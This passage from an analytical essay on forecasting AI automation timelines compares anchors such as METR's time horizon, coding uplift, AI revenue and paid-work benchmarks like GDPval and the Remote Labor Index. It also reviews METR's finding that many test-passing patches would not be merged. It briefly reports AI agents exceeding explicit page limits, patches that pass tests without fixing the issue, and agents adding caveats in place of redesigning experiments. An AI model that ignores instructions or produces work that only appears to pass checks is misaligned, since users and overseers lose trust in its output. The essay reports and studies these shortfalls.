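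The threshold argument needs a test, because its supporters could otherwise say after every weak result that the threshold was a little higher. In the ten-step example, the threshold depends on how long the steps take by hand and how long checking takes. Researchers could measure both in a real job, calculate how reliable AI would have to be, and see whether workers start handing over whole sequences of steps when it reaches that level. If AI passed the calculated threshold and experienced users still saved no time, the argument would have failed for that job.

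If capability tests are leading indicators, they should also predict which occupations change first. Among the 44 occupations GDPval covers, output should tend to rise earliest in those where models first matched professionals. Regulation would complicate a comparison between nurses and software developers, but it should matter much less in one between editors and sales managers.

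## The view that forecasts should extrapolate measures of real work

A third group of forecasters would change the anchor, the measured quantity whose trend a forecast extends. If benchmark scores are a poor guide to what AI does at work, they would extend a trend in something closer to economic value, such as how much AI speeds up programmers or how much customers pay for it. Some would drop benchmarks altogether, while the AI Futures Project keeps time horizon as one of several anchors. Changing the anchor does not necessarily lead to later dates, and the dates predicted by people who favour the change differ by many years.

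### The case against time horizon as the only anchor

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave two reasons for looking beyond METR's time horizon trend. First, nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Second, forecasters disagree about the shape of the trend, and that shape can affect a forecast more than anything METR has measured.

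On the first point, Kokotajlo asked in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough, or whether 100 years would be needed. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter, or about ten doublings, so at four months per doubling the choice shifts the forecast date by nearly three and a half years. Even colleagues who share a model have not settled the question. Kokotajlo has suggested that an Automated Coder need only handle tasks long enough for its horizon to start growing faster than the length of the tasks it faces. A co-author at the AI Futures Project, comparing their forecasts, admitted to not fully understanding this suggestion.

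The horizon also depends on which tasks and what success rate a forecaster picks. For easily checked software tasks, Redwood Research forecast a horizon of years to decades at 50% success, but something more like hours or days at 90%.

The dispute about shape starts from the idea that AI will eventually outdo people on tasks of any length, which means the horizon must at some point become infinite. Steady doubling would never get it there, so each doubling should come faster than the last. Kokotajlo prefers this "superexponential" curve on theoretical grounds. In December 2025, replacing it with steady doubling and leaving his other assumptions alone moved his forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Steady doubling at the recent four-month pace gave 2030. Although the speed-up since 2024 fits the steeper curve, Kokotajlo thought it more likely came from companies putting far more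 computing power into reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which they cannot keep increasing at that rate.

Time horizon remains useful. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project still called it the best individual piece of evidence about coding automation.

### Three tests for an anchor

These complaints suggest three requirements for a good anchor, and no current candidate meets all of them. Forecasters should know roughly what value the anchor will have at the milestone, its trend should be regular enough to extrapolate, and researchers should be able to measure it without a large bias.

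| Anchor | Value at the milestone | Regularity of the trend | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Unknown, perhaps infinite | Steady growth since 2019, future shape disputed | Good up to about 16 hours, costly beyond |
| Coding uplift | Roughly known for the Automated Coder | Few comparable readings | Mostly self-reports |
| AI company revenue | Rough for remote work, a guess for coding | Very fast growth, which usually slows | Good totals, inconsistent accounting |
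| Scores on paid-work suites | Unclear, since a top score need not mean an automated job | Stops at the ceiling | Careful grading of simplified work |
| Share of tasks delegated | Clear only for full autonomy | Very few readings | Companies report on themselves |

Uplift does best on the first test. In the AI Futures Project's full model, coding uplift is 32 when the Automated Coder arrives, while Kokotajlo prefers 20. The project extrapolates the amount of uplift above 1, so the figures to compare are 31 and 19. They are less than one doubling apart, a gap of three to four months at Kokotajlo's pace of five months per doubling. However, both estimates come from the project's own modelling and judgement, and nobody has yet observed a company at that point.

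A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update objected that speeding programmers up is different from replacing them, since an AI that makes a programmer many times faster may still produce nothing without one. A reply defended uplift as a proxy, arguing that AI is taking over coding gradually, until it can do all of it. That argument holds if the last tasks are not much harder to hand over than the earlier ones. A later comment pointed out that the proxy could be wrong in either direction. Managers might start asking AI directly for finished software well before uplift reaches 32, or the best programmers might pass 32 while managers still needed them.

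Uplift does worse on the second test. The project draws partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a median from 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent and the second is a geometric mean. The project accepts that staff probably exaggerate, but argues that this doesn't affect the growth rate unless the exaggeration is increasing. That is right if staff always overstate the excess of uplift over 1 by the same factor, but the level would still be wrong. If they reported twice the true excess, a forecaster who treated the latest survey as accurate would be one doubling time, or five months, too early.

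The share of work that companies delegate to AI seems even closer to the milestone. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes tracking it with a scale of automation levels, from AL0 to AL5, for each type of AI research task. Anthropic has reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, but the fully autonomous share is still zero. The fully autonomous share matters most for replacing programmers, and a forecaster cannot extend a growth rate from zero. A forecaster who uses the 26% instead has to guess how leading a task turns into doing it alone. Anthropic also publishes only totals, so outsiders can't see whether coding is ahead of other research work. OpenAI reports success rates by type of task but no automation levels.

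*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes other measures, including how researchers divide their time and how much of a company's research spending goes on capital. That share should rise as spending on computing power replaces spending on salaries, but it would also rise if a company bought more chips for experiments without automating any work.

### Revenue

Revenue has obvious attractions as an anchor. Customers pay for what they find useful, and sales do not stop at 100%.

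Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gave the clearest economic reasoning in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He argued that no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, so nobody knows what score to wait for. He could at least estimate a threshold for revenue. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, so these jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the global figure would be around $30 trillion. Erdil cut this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

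Erdil then extrapolated the revenue of NVIDIA, whose chips most AI companies use. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach the $20 trillion threshold in seven or eight years. But since early 2023, annualized revenue had grown by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, $80 billion a year, reaching the threshold would take about 250 years. Erdil thought that was far too pessimistic and chose a path between the two, with growth slowing by about 30% at each doubling. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away. The threshold did little to settle the date, because the same revenue data could support estimates from eight years to centuries.

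He expected growth to slow, but so far it has not, at least at the companies that sell AI models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. That revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. If it tripled every year, AI revenue would be as large as today's world economy in about six years. The paper does not treat this as a reasonable forecast, but uses it to show that either growth slows within six years or AI reshapes the economy.

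They also explain why forecasters can't use recent growth to predict which will happen. Revenue rises both when models improve and when more people adopt existing models, so it would probably keep growing for a while even if progress stopped. ChatGPT and GPT-4 increased OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, but it only tripled the following year. Coding agents may have started a similar burst of growth. Whether another follows depends on whether AI reaches a new level of usefulness, such as handling large projects, which is what the forecaster is trying to predict.

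The supply of computing power also complicates extrapolating from revenue. Erdil found that AI revenue per unit of computing power had stayed fairly constant since ChatGPT's release, at around $10,000 a year for the equivalent of one NVIDIA H100 chip, although models had become far more capable. On those figures, extrapolating revenue up to early 2025 meant extrapolating the supply of chips. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its revenue method leaves out changes in profit margins and in how much computing power companies use to serve customers.

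Competition can also hold revenue down. One of the project's readers noted that if several companies offer comparable models, prices may fall while capability keeps rising. Another suspected that pilot schemes and supplier financing were inflating sales in 2026, but gave no figures.

Even the revenue totals are hard to compare across companies. When customers buy through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only its share of the payment, while Anthropic counts all of it. Google does not report the relevant sales separately, so Epoch AI estimated Google DeepMind's revenue from app downloads and website visits, allowing for a fivefold error in revenue per user. Revenue is good evidence that AI is useful and that companies can afford to keep building it. But it is the weakest of the AI Futures Project's three anchors for predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive, because many things can change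 sales without changing what AI can do.

### Tests built from paid work

Paid-work suites such as GDPval avoid the problems of price and supply, but they are still benchmarks, because someone chose the tasks, wrote down what the AI would need and fixed a way to grade the answers. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that this has already made GDPval a disappointing leading indicator. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts shortly after the test came out, while AI's economic effects remained muted. A lag of a few months is weak evidence against GDPval, since a leading indicator is supposed to move first. The bigger problem is that once models match the experts, further gains in the score are less and less informative about how much of the job remains.

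Forecasts based on these measures also depend on the threshold chosen for success. Mertens and colleagues extrapolated from workers' ratings of AI answers and projected success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at a quality that managers would find just sufficient. For superior quality, the range was 78% to 91%. Near-perfect success at the quality of an average worker might take until 2035. The relevant date is therefore about 2030 for an employer that can tolerate one bad answer in ten, and several years later for one that can tolerate almost none. The trend is fairly smooth, but forecasters can't use it to determine which kind of employer is typical.

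### Forecasting from one person's job

The Epoch essay instead gave AI some of its author's own work. The author chose three tasks that Epoch staff had done and that seemed likely to be hard for AI, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and estimated when AI would produce something good enough to use.

| Task | Result in early 2026 | Chance by end of 2026 | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface for a complex economic model | Working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
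| Write an article from supplied survey data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many small faults that rewriting was easier | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | Main text copied to Substack, footnotes invented | 10%, very slowly | Mid-2028 |

The failures had little in common. Claude Code quickly built an attractive website for the economic model, which has more than forty parameters, but its simulations differed greatly from the originals. Claude Opus 4.5's first draft of the article had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions. In response to about forty comments, it fixed some faults and introduced others. The publishing job, about two hours of tedious work for a person, went worst. Claude's browser extension struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT's browser, Atlas, copied it, but at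 one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled post to more than ten thousand subscribers.

A trial like this includes things that test designers find hard to write down, such as an editor's taste and the quirks of publishing software. It also applies the right standard, because the person who would have to use the work decides whether it is good enough. The trial is also cheap, whereas Epoch estimates that expert time for GDPval's 1,320 tasks alone would have cost around $700,000.

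However, three tasks provide very little statistical evidence. An AI that could do half of all such tasks would still fail three in a row one time in eight. One person judged the results, knowing that they came from AI, and compared the AI-written article with one that person had already published. The author acknowledges that a more practised user might have got better work out of the same systems. Because the tasks were meant to be hard, the failures can't be used to estimate how much of the job AI could already do.

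The dates are also not predictions of when the job will disappear. The author expects to move to other work as AI takes over these tasks, and to keep the job for a handful of years after that. For instance, if AI starts writing better podcast questions, the difficult part becomes asking good follow-ups during the conversation. People often discover such obstacles only when they reach them, so a forecast that treats a job as a short list of tasks will usually be too early.

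The forecasts also rely on the benchmark trends they were meant to improve on. For the web interface, the author started from METR's time horizon, expecting it to reach about a day by the end of 2026. For the publishing task, the essay cites evidence that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter but grow at about the same rate. A five-hour horizon then becomes three to seven and a half minutes, which is four to just over five doublings short of a two-hour task. At the author's assumed rate of two doublings a year, AI reaches two hours between early and late 2028, which fits the even odds given for mid-2028. At four months per doubling, the range becomes June to November 2027. Only the article had no trend to extend, so the author used what the essay calls "vibes-based forecasting".

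So the forecast took its threshold from the real task and its pace from a benchmark. This is sensible while measures of real work are so few and so recent, but the forecast could be wrong if progress on real work is faster or slower than progress on the benchmark.

Repeating the exercise would fix much of this. The author suggests that economists, lawyers and mathematicians try it with their own work. If 100 people each tested three tasks, the sampling error on the overall success rate would be about six percentage points either way, provided the tasks were a fair sample. They would then have to repeat the tests with later models, keeping the difficulty of the tasks and the standard of acceptance the same. Kokotajlo wanted coding uplift studies every six months for the same reason. A six-monthly series that began in early 2027 would have five readings by early 2029, some months after the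 median date he forecast in April 2026 for the Automated Coder.

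## Whether work that passes automated tests is work people would accept

In programming, researchers can directly measure part of the gap between benchmarks and real work by running AI-written code through automated tests and then showing it to people who know what the software needs. METR has done this twice, and both times the reviewers accepted much less of the code than had passed the tests.

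### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from twelve popular open-source Python projects. Each problem began as an issue, usually a bug report, that a programmer later resolved. The AI system gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of edits that resolves the issue. The patch counts as a success only if it passes both the Fail-to-Pass tests, which failed because of the bug, and the Pass-to-Pass tests, which already passed before the patch (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). An experienced engineer could fix about 90% of the problems in under an hour.

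According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, passing the first group of tests means the patch solves the issue, and passing the second means it hasn't broken unrelated code. Both conclusions depend on how much the tests cover. If a function mishandles negative numbers and the only test uses −1, a patch that fixes only −1 will pass.

A project's maintainers decide which changes go into its code, and when they read a patch they might catch faults that the automated tests miss. They also have to work with the code afterwards. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists faults that a passing patch can still have, including duplicated logic, fragile assumptions and poor error handling. Some of these do no harm at first but make the software harder to change later.

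### METR's merge study

In March 2026, METR published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that maintainers can merge into a project or send back. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests, and METR used the other 31 to check whether the tests had rejected good work.

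The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. This blinding matters because reviewers hold AI-written code to a different standard. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept changes without asking for more explanation, once the changes had passed automatic checks. For changes that only reorganize code, 146 respondents were less willing when AI had written the change, and 21 were more willing. Despite the blinding, METR's maintainers may have recognized AI's style in some patches.

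METR asked the maintainers to ignore whether a patch included its own tests, which favoured the AI models. They also had to review without the automatic checks they normally use, though METR told them the patches had passed a grader.

Reviewers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR added 47 patches that human programmers had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by this baseline:

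adjusted acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

A model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjustment doesn't change test scores, because all the human patches pass the tests.

On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points above their raw acceptance rates and 24.2 points above their adjusted ones, with a standard error of 2.7. These figures imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Even after adjustment, maintainers would have rejected more than 40% of the patches that passed, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

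The adjustment is right if maintainers reject good patches equally often whoever wrote them, and never accept bad ones. It also rests on only 47 patches, so the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the average gap between 16 and 29 points. The gap is real, but its size is less certain than METR's standard error implies, because that figure excludes uncertainty in the baseline.

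METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited had tests that reject correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, OpenAI had picked problems on which models did badly or inconsistently. Even so, the audit found such tests in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If maintainers would have accepted some of the patches that these tests rejected, METR's gap is too wide.

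### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

Many patches were rejected for code quality, such as being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the project. Some did not fix the issue at all, which is the most serious problem for the benchmark's credibility because the tests are meant to detect that failure.

The mix of faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches were accepted much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but more of them also passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though many patches that would earlier have failed the tests were now faulted only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models in that respect.

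Better tests would catch some of these faults. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes SWE-ABS, a project that added harder tests to the benchmark. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or about a fifth. But the SWE-ABS team first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 problems because those tests required particular features of the human solution. Stricter tests can reject more good work as well as more bad work, and no such test can measure whether code is pleasant to maintain.

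Maintainers make mistakes too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined AI-written patches meant to make software run faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine produced no significant gain or made performance worse.

### Whether the gap was widening

Test scores in METR's study rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 20 points, so the data are compatible with no difference.

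When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. This restriction removes GPT-5, which passed about as many tests as the other recent models but had a low acceptance rate among maintainers. Because GPT-5 was one of the newest models in the study, it had pulled down the end of the acceptance trend. Without it, each trend line is fitted to four models. The result also varied by project, with the gap widening by more than 20 points a year for Sphinx and pytest but narrowing by 12 for scikit-learn.

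A LessWrong post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, went further and argued from the same acceptance rates that AI programming had not improved for over a year. Its author left out parts of the data in turn and tested how well different trends predicted them. A flat line had a lower squared error than a rising one (0.0100 versus 0.0129). With only five models, a flat line can easily predict better even if there is real growth. One reply also objected that the study mixed Anthropic's Sonnet models with its flagship Opus and stopped before Opus 4.5, which many programmers considered a clear improvement.

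The 9.6-point difference, even if real, is consistent with AI getting better at both passing tests and writing acceptable code. METR's adjusted and unadjusted trends imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. If maintainers always accepted 58% of the patches that pass, a 28-point rise in test scores would raise acceptance by 16 points, and the gap would widen by 12 points a year. That is slightly more than METR observed, even though the passing patches in this example are no worse than before.

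### Longer programming tasks

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) reported an earlier, smaller comparison using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The human solutions changed over 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the merge study. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

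None of the four passing patches included adequate tests, a flaw the later study told maintainers to overlook. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready to merge, about a third of the time the original work took. So a patch that no maintainer would merge can still save time, as long as writing the instructions and reviewing the result don't take up all the remaining time.

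These results are rough. The reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers and knew they were reading AI's work, and the study had no baseline of human patches. Both projects also have unusually high standards. METR still thought the gap helped explain why programmers in its field trial were slower with AI, even though the same model had a time horizon of about an hour on its benchmark.

### Research without a test to pass

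AI research often has no equivalent of a passing test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The papers' human authors then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble what it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments.

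The agents did all the engineering themselves, apart from one bug in the agent software. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted the results expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the human authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped them after weak experiments on small or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

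Feedback from AI reviewers did not fix the drafts. Over many rounds, the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to redesign the experiments. Advice from an experienced colleague might have worked better, but Kirgis and colleagues did not test that.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the work. The study also had no human baseline like METR's. That would be a serious problem if the scores had been close, since NeurIPS's own experiments suggest that about half of its accepted papers would fail a second review. Scores of 1 and 2 are harder to explain as noise. Kapoor and Narayanan belong to the core team, and the paper discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement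 is near. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on one of the questions with different agent software, failed in much the same ways.

The result matters more for forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher than for forecasts of an Automated Coder, because the agents' programming was good enough. The study covers only one point in time, so it can't show how quickly the agents' research judgement is improving.

### How much better AI might do

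METR does not claim that its merge study found a limit on what AI can do. Each agent submitted one patch and could not respond to comments, as human programmers usually can. AI-written code does much better when a person helps finish it. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on 25,264 pull requests that agents produced between May and July 2025. In most cases a single developer read the agent's code, made any necessary fixes and decided whether to merge it. Developers merged about 81% of the requests. This figure isn't comparable with METR's because the developers had often chosen the tasks and run the agents themselves, and the study did not track later bugs.

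Better instructions might also remove many faults of style, and METR thinks they probably would. Epoch AI, whose test runs supplied the patches, has since substantially upgraded its agent software, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Instructions seem less likely to help when an agent has misunderstood the issue. Agents also don't always follow instructions. Kirgis and colleagues' agents exceeded explicit page limits.

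Standards of acceptance may also change. If AI takes over maintenance, it may matter less whether people find code easy to read, though METR thought in 2025 that good documentation and tests would probably remain useful as projects grew. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which three in four maintainers already used AI to help vet submissions. Maintainers of large projects estimated that nearly a third of incoming changes were low-quality or AI-generated, which could equally make them stricter about what they accept.

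The newest model in the merge study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Joel Becker, who worked on the study, argued in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* that if capabilities double every three to six months, AI quickly closes even twofold to tenfold gaps. At those rates, such a gap would delay a milestone by 3 to 20 months, if acceptable work improves as fast as benchmark scores do.

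### What this means for a forecast

The merge study is much better evidence of a gap in level than of a gap in slope. METR converted the study's results into 50% time horizons, once using the tests and once using the maintainers' decisions. The last column below shows how long AI would take to make up the difference if horizons doubled every four months.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers | Delay |
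|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 13 months |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 17 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 11 months |

A forecaster who has made no other allowance for quality could reasonably add about a year to their timeline. The individual horizons are unreliable because most of the benchmark's problems take similar amounts of time. METR also does not describe adjusting them for the human baseline, so noise in reviewers' judgments may account for part of each delay. The data on slope are too imprecise to use, because the confidence interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 to 2 months.

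Adding a year may not be enough for a milestone that requires high reliability. If maintainers kept accepting only 58% of passing patches, even a perfect test score would leave the acceptance rate far below 80%, the success rate that Kokotajlo uses for the Automated Coder. The quality of passing patches would have to improve too. Claude Sonnet 4.5's progress on code quality suggests that it can, but this is evidence from only one model.

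METR's *Notes* page, which lists its informal research, showed no repeat of the merge study by mid-November 2026. A useful repeat would need new issues, because OpenAI found that models had learned from published solutions to the old ones. It should include current models from several companies and new patches from Claude Sonnet 4.5, all reviewed by the same maintainers, so that a change in standards doesn't look like progress. With 400 human patches instead of 47, the baseline's standard error would fall from about 7 points to a little over 2. Doubling the 15-month span of model releases would roughly halve the uncertainty in the trend.

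The tasks should range from minutes to several days, and agents should get a second attempt after seeing the maintainers' comments. The most informative result would be the share of passing patches that maintainers accept at each task length. If maintainers accepted a larger share from newer models at every length, forecasters could shorten the delay. If the share fell steeply as tasks got longer, they would need to add more time for milestones that depend on long projects.

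## What test suites built from professional and freelance work show

METR could compare automated tests with maintainers' decisions because programmers write tests for their code. Sales quotes and bathroom designs don't come with such tests, so suites covering other kinds of paid work mostly rely on people to judge the results. The best scores on two of these suites, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, have risen quickly since late 2025, but it is hard to say what score would mean that AI can do someone's job.

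### How the suites are built

OpenAI's GDPval draws its tasks from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, Patwardhan and colleagues chose the mainly digital occupations that pay the most in total wages. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers earn a combined $3 trillion or so a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work.

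The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is built from finished jobs. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought most of the projects from freelancers on the hiring website Upwork, for an average of $41 each. They left out physical work, projects that require talking to a client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out back-end programming, which evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser. The remaining 240 projects lean heavily towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling.

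APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers three highly paid professions. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) report that professionals wrote the benchmark's tasks and that language models then helped make them harder. Low scores therefore partly reflect how Mercor designed the tasks. SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses freelance programming jobs from Upwork worth $1 million in total. In some tasks the model writes code, and in others it acts as a manager and chooses between proposals.

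| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | SWE-Lancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 | Over 1,400 |
| Source | Written by professionals | Past freelance projects | Written by professionals, then made harder | Past freelance jobs |
| Materials | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well | The software's code |
| Grading | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's | Evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's | An AI checks the answer against a list of facts | Automated tests, or the real manager's choice |
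| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours | Tasks valued by price |
| Example | Prepare a quote for a medical equipment customer from a price list | Make a 3D model and five animations of earbuds from photographs | Decide whether data exposed in a breach is personal data under EU law | Fix a bug or add a feature |

The human times are not comparable across suites. In the Remote Labor Index, freelancers reported their own times, and the average is well above the median of 11.5 hours because a few projects took more than 100 hours. Clients paid an average of $633 per project, or about $22 an hour. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than $633, so a two-hour task in APEX-Agents may be worth as much as a week of freelance animation.

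Grading takes a lot of skilled labour. GDPval's graders work in the relevant occupation, see the deliverables without labels, and spend over an hour on each comparison. They agree with one another 71% of the time. The blinding is imperfect because the output of each company's models has recognizable patterns, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

In the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. They take about 11 minutes on average and agree 94.4% of the time. Almost every project failed, however, so evaluators could agree this often by chance. Two who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI's work becomes more complex.

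### GDPval and the meaning of parity

When OpenAI launched GDPval, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. By February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

A tie counts as a success for the AI on this measure, so parity with experts is a little higher than 50%. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%. Two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each have a win-or-tie rate of 57%. Claude Opus 4.1 was below that level, and GPT-5.2 Pro, at 74%, was well above it.

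Some of the increase may have little to do with professional skill. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% are set at a time that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened. But this advantage could explain only a few points of the 37-point rise.

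### The Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 16%

The Remote Labor Index started much lower, with the best agent, Manus, completing 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240, in October 2025. Evaluators rejected 46% of all the agents' deliverables for poor quality and 36% for being incomplete, with faults such as an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data visualization.

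The best score was still only 4.2% in February 2026, from Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The work was still often poor. The announcement shows three of Fable 5's deliverables, including a redesigned engagement ring, and says a client would not have accepted any of them.

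Some accounts of the same test give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, which corresponds to 35 successes out of 218 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators could score only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic then suspended the model for all users until 1 July. If Fable 5 had failed every missing project, its score would have been 14.6%.

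The 15.8% figure, which is also on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, matches 38 successes out of 240. Fable 5 therefore probably succeeded on three of the 22 missing projects once it was available again. The two figures are close enough that a forecaster can use either.

### Better models or better tools

The agents tested in July also had more resources and feedback than those tested in October. According to Brand and Burnham, the original tests had a one-hour limit and provided little of the software the projects required. In July, each agent had up to 24 hours and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The spending limit per project rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

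The Center for AI Safety has not reported running an older model under the new conditions, so nobody can say exactly how much of the rise came from those conditions. The evaluators had already extended the time limit and added software when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which scored only 3.75%. Those changes alone did not help that model much, though a stronger model might make better use of the extra time.

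In the other comparison, between models tested in July, Fable 5 scored 7.5 percentage points more than Opus 4.8 with the same tools but a larger budget. More than half of the 13.3-point rise since October therefore depended on having a better model. The remaining 5.8 points, from Manus to Opus 4.8, could have come from better models, better tools or both.

When OpenAI instructed GPT-5 to check its GDPval work carefully and made other small changes, graders' preference for its work rose by five percentage points. Such improvements are real because employers can use the same tools and prompts, but forecasters shouldn't assume they will recur every eight months.

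### Extending the trend

A score can't go above 100%, so a straight line through an automation rate eventually gives impossible results. Forecasters can avoid this by working with log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the automation rate as a fraction. A steady rise in log-odds produces an S-shaped curve in p.

The log-odds of the automation rate rose from −3.66 at launch (a score of 2.5%) to −1.65 in July (16.1%), or about 0.25 a month over eight months. If they keep rising at that pace, the automation rate will reach 50% (log-odds of 0) 6.6 months after July, in early 2027. It will reach 90% (log-odds of 2.20) 15.3 months after July, in about October 2027. Using 15.8% instead of 16.1% delays both dates by about a week.

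These dates are very fragile because they come from two points. The table shows how many months after July 2026 the line reaches each level under other reasonable choices.

| Scores and method | Months to 50% | Months to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% and 16.1%, log-odds | 7 | 15 |
| 2.5% and 16.1%, constant gain in percentage points | 20 | 43 |
| 2.5% and 8.3%, log-odds, leaving out Fable 5 | 15 | 29 |
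| 4.2% in February and 15.8% in July, log-odds | 6 | 13 |
| Only the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 counted as eight months' progress, log-odds | 18 | 43 |

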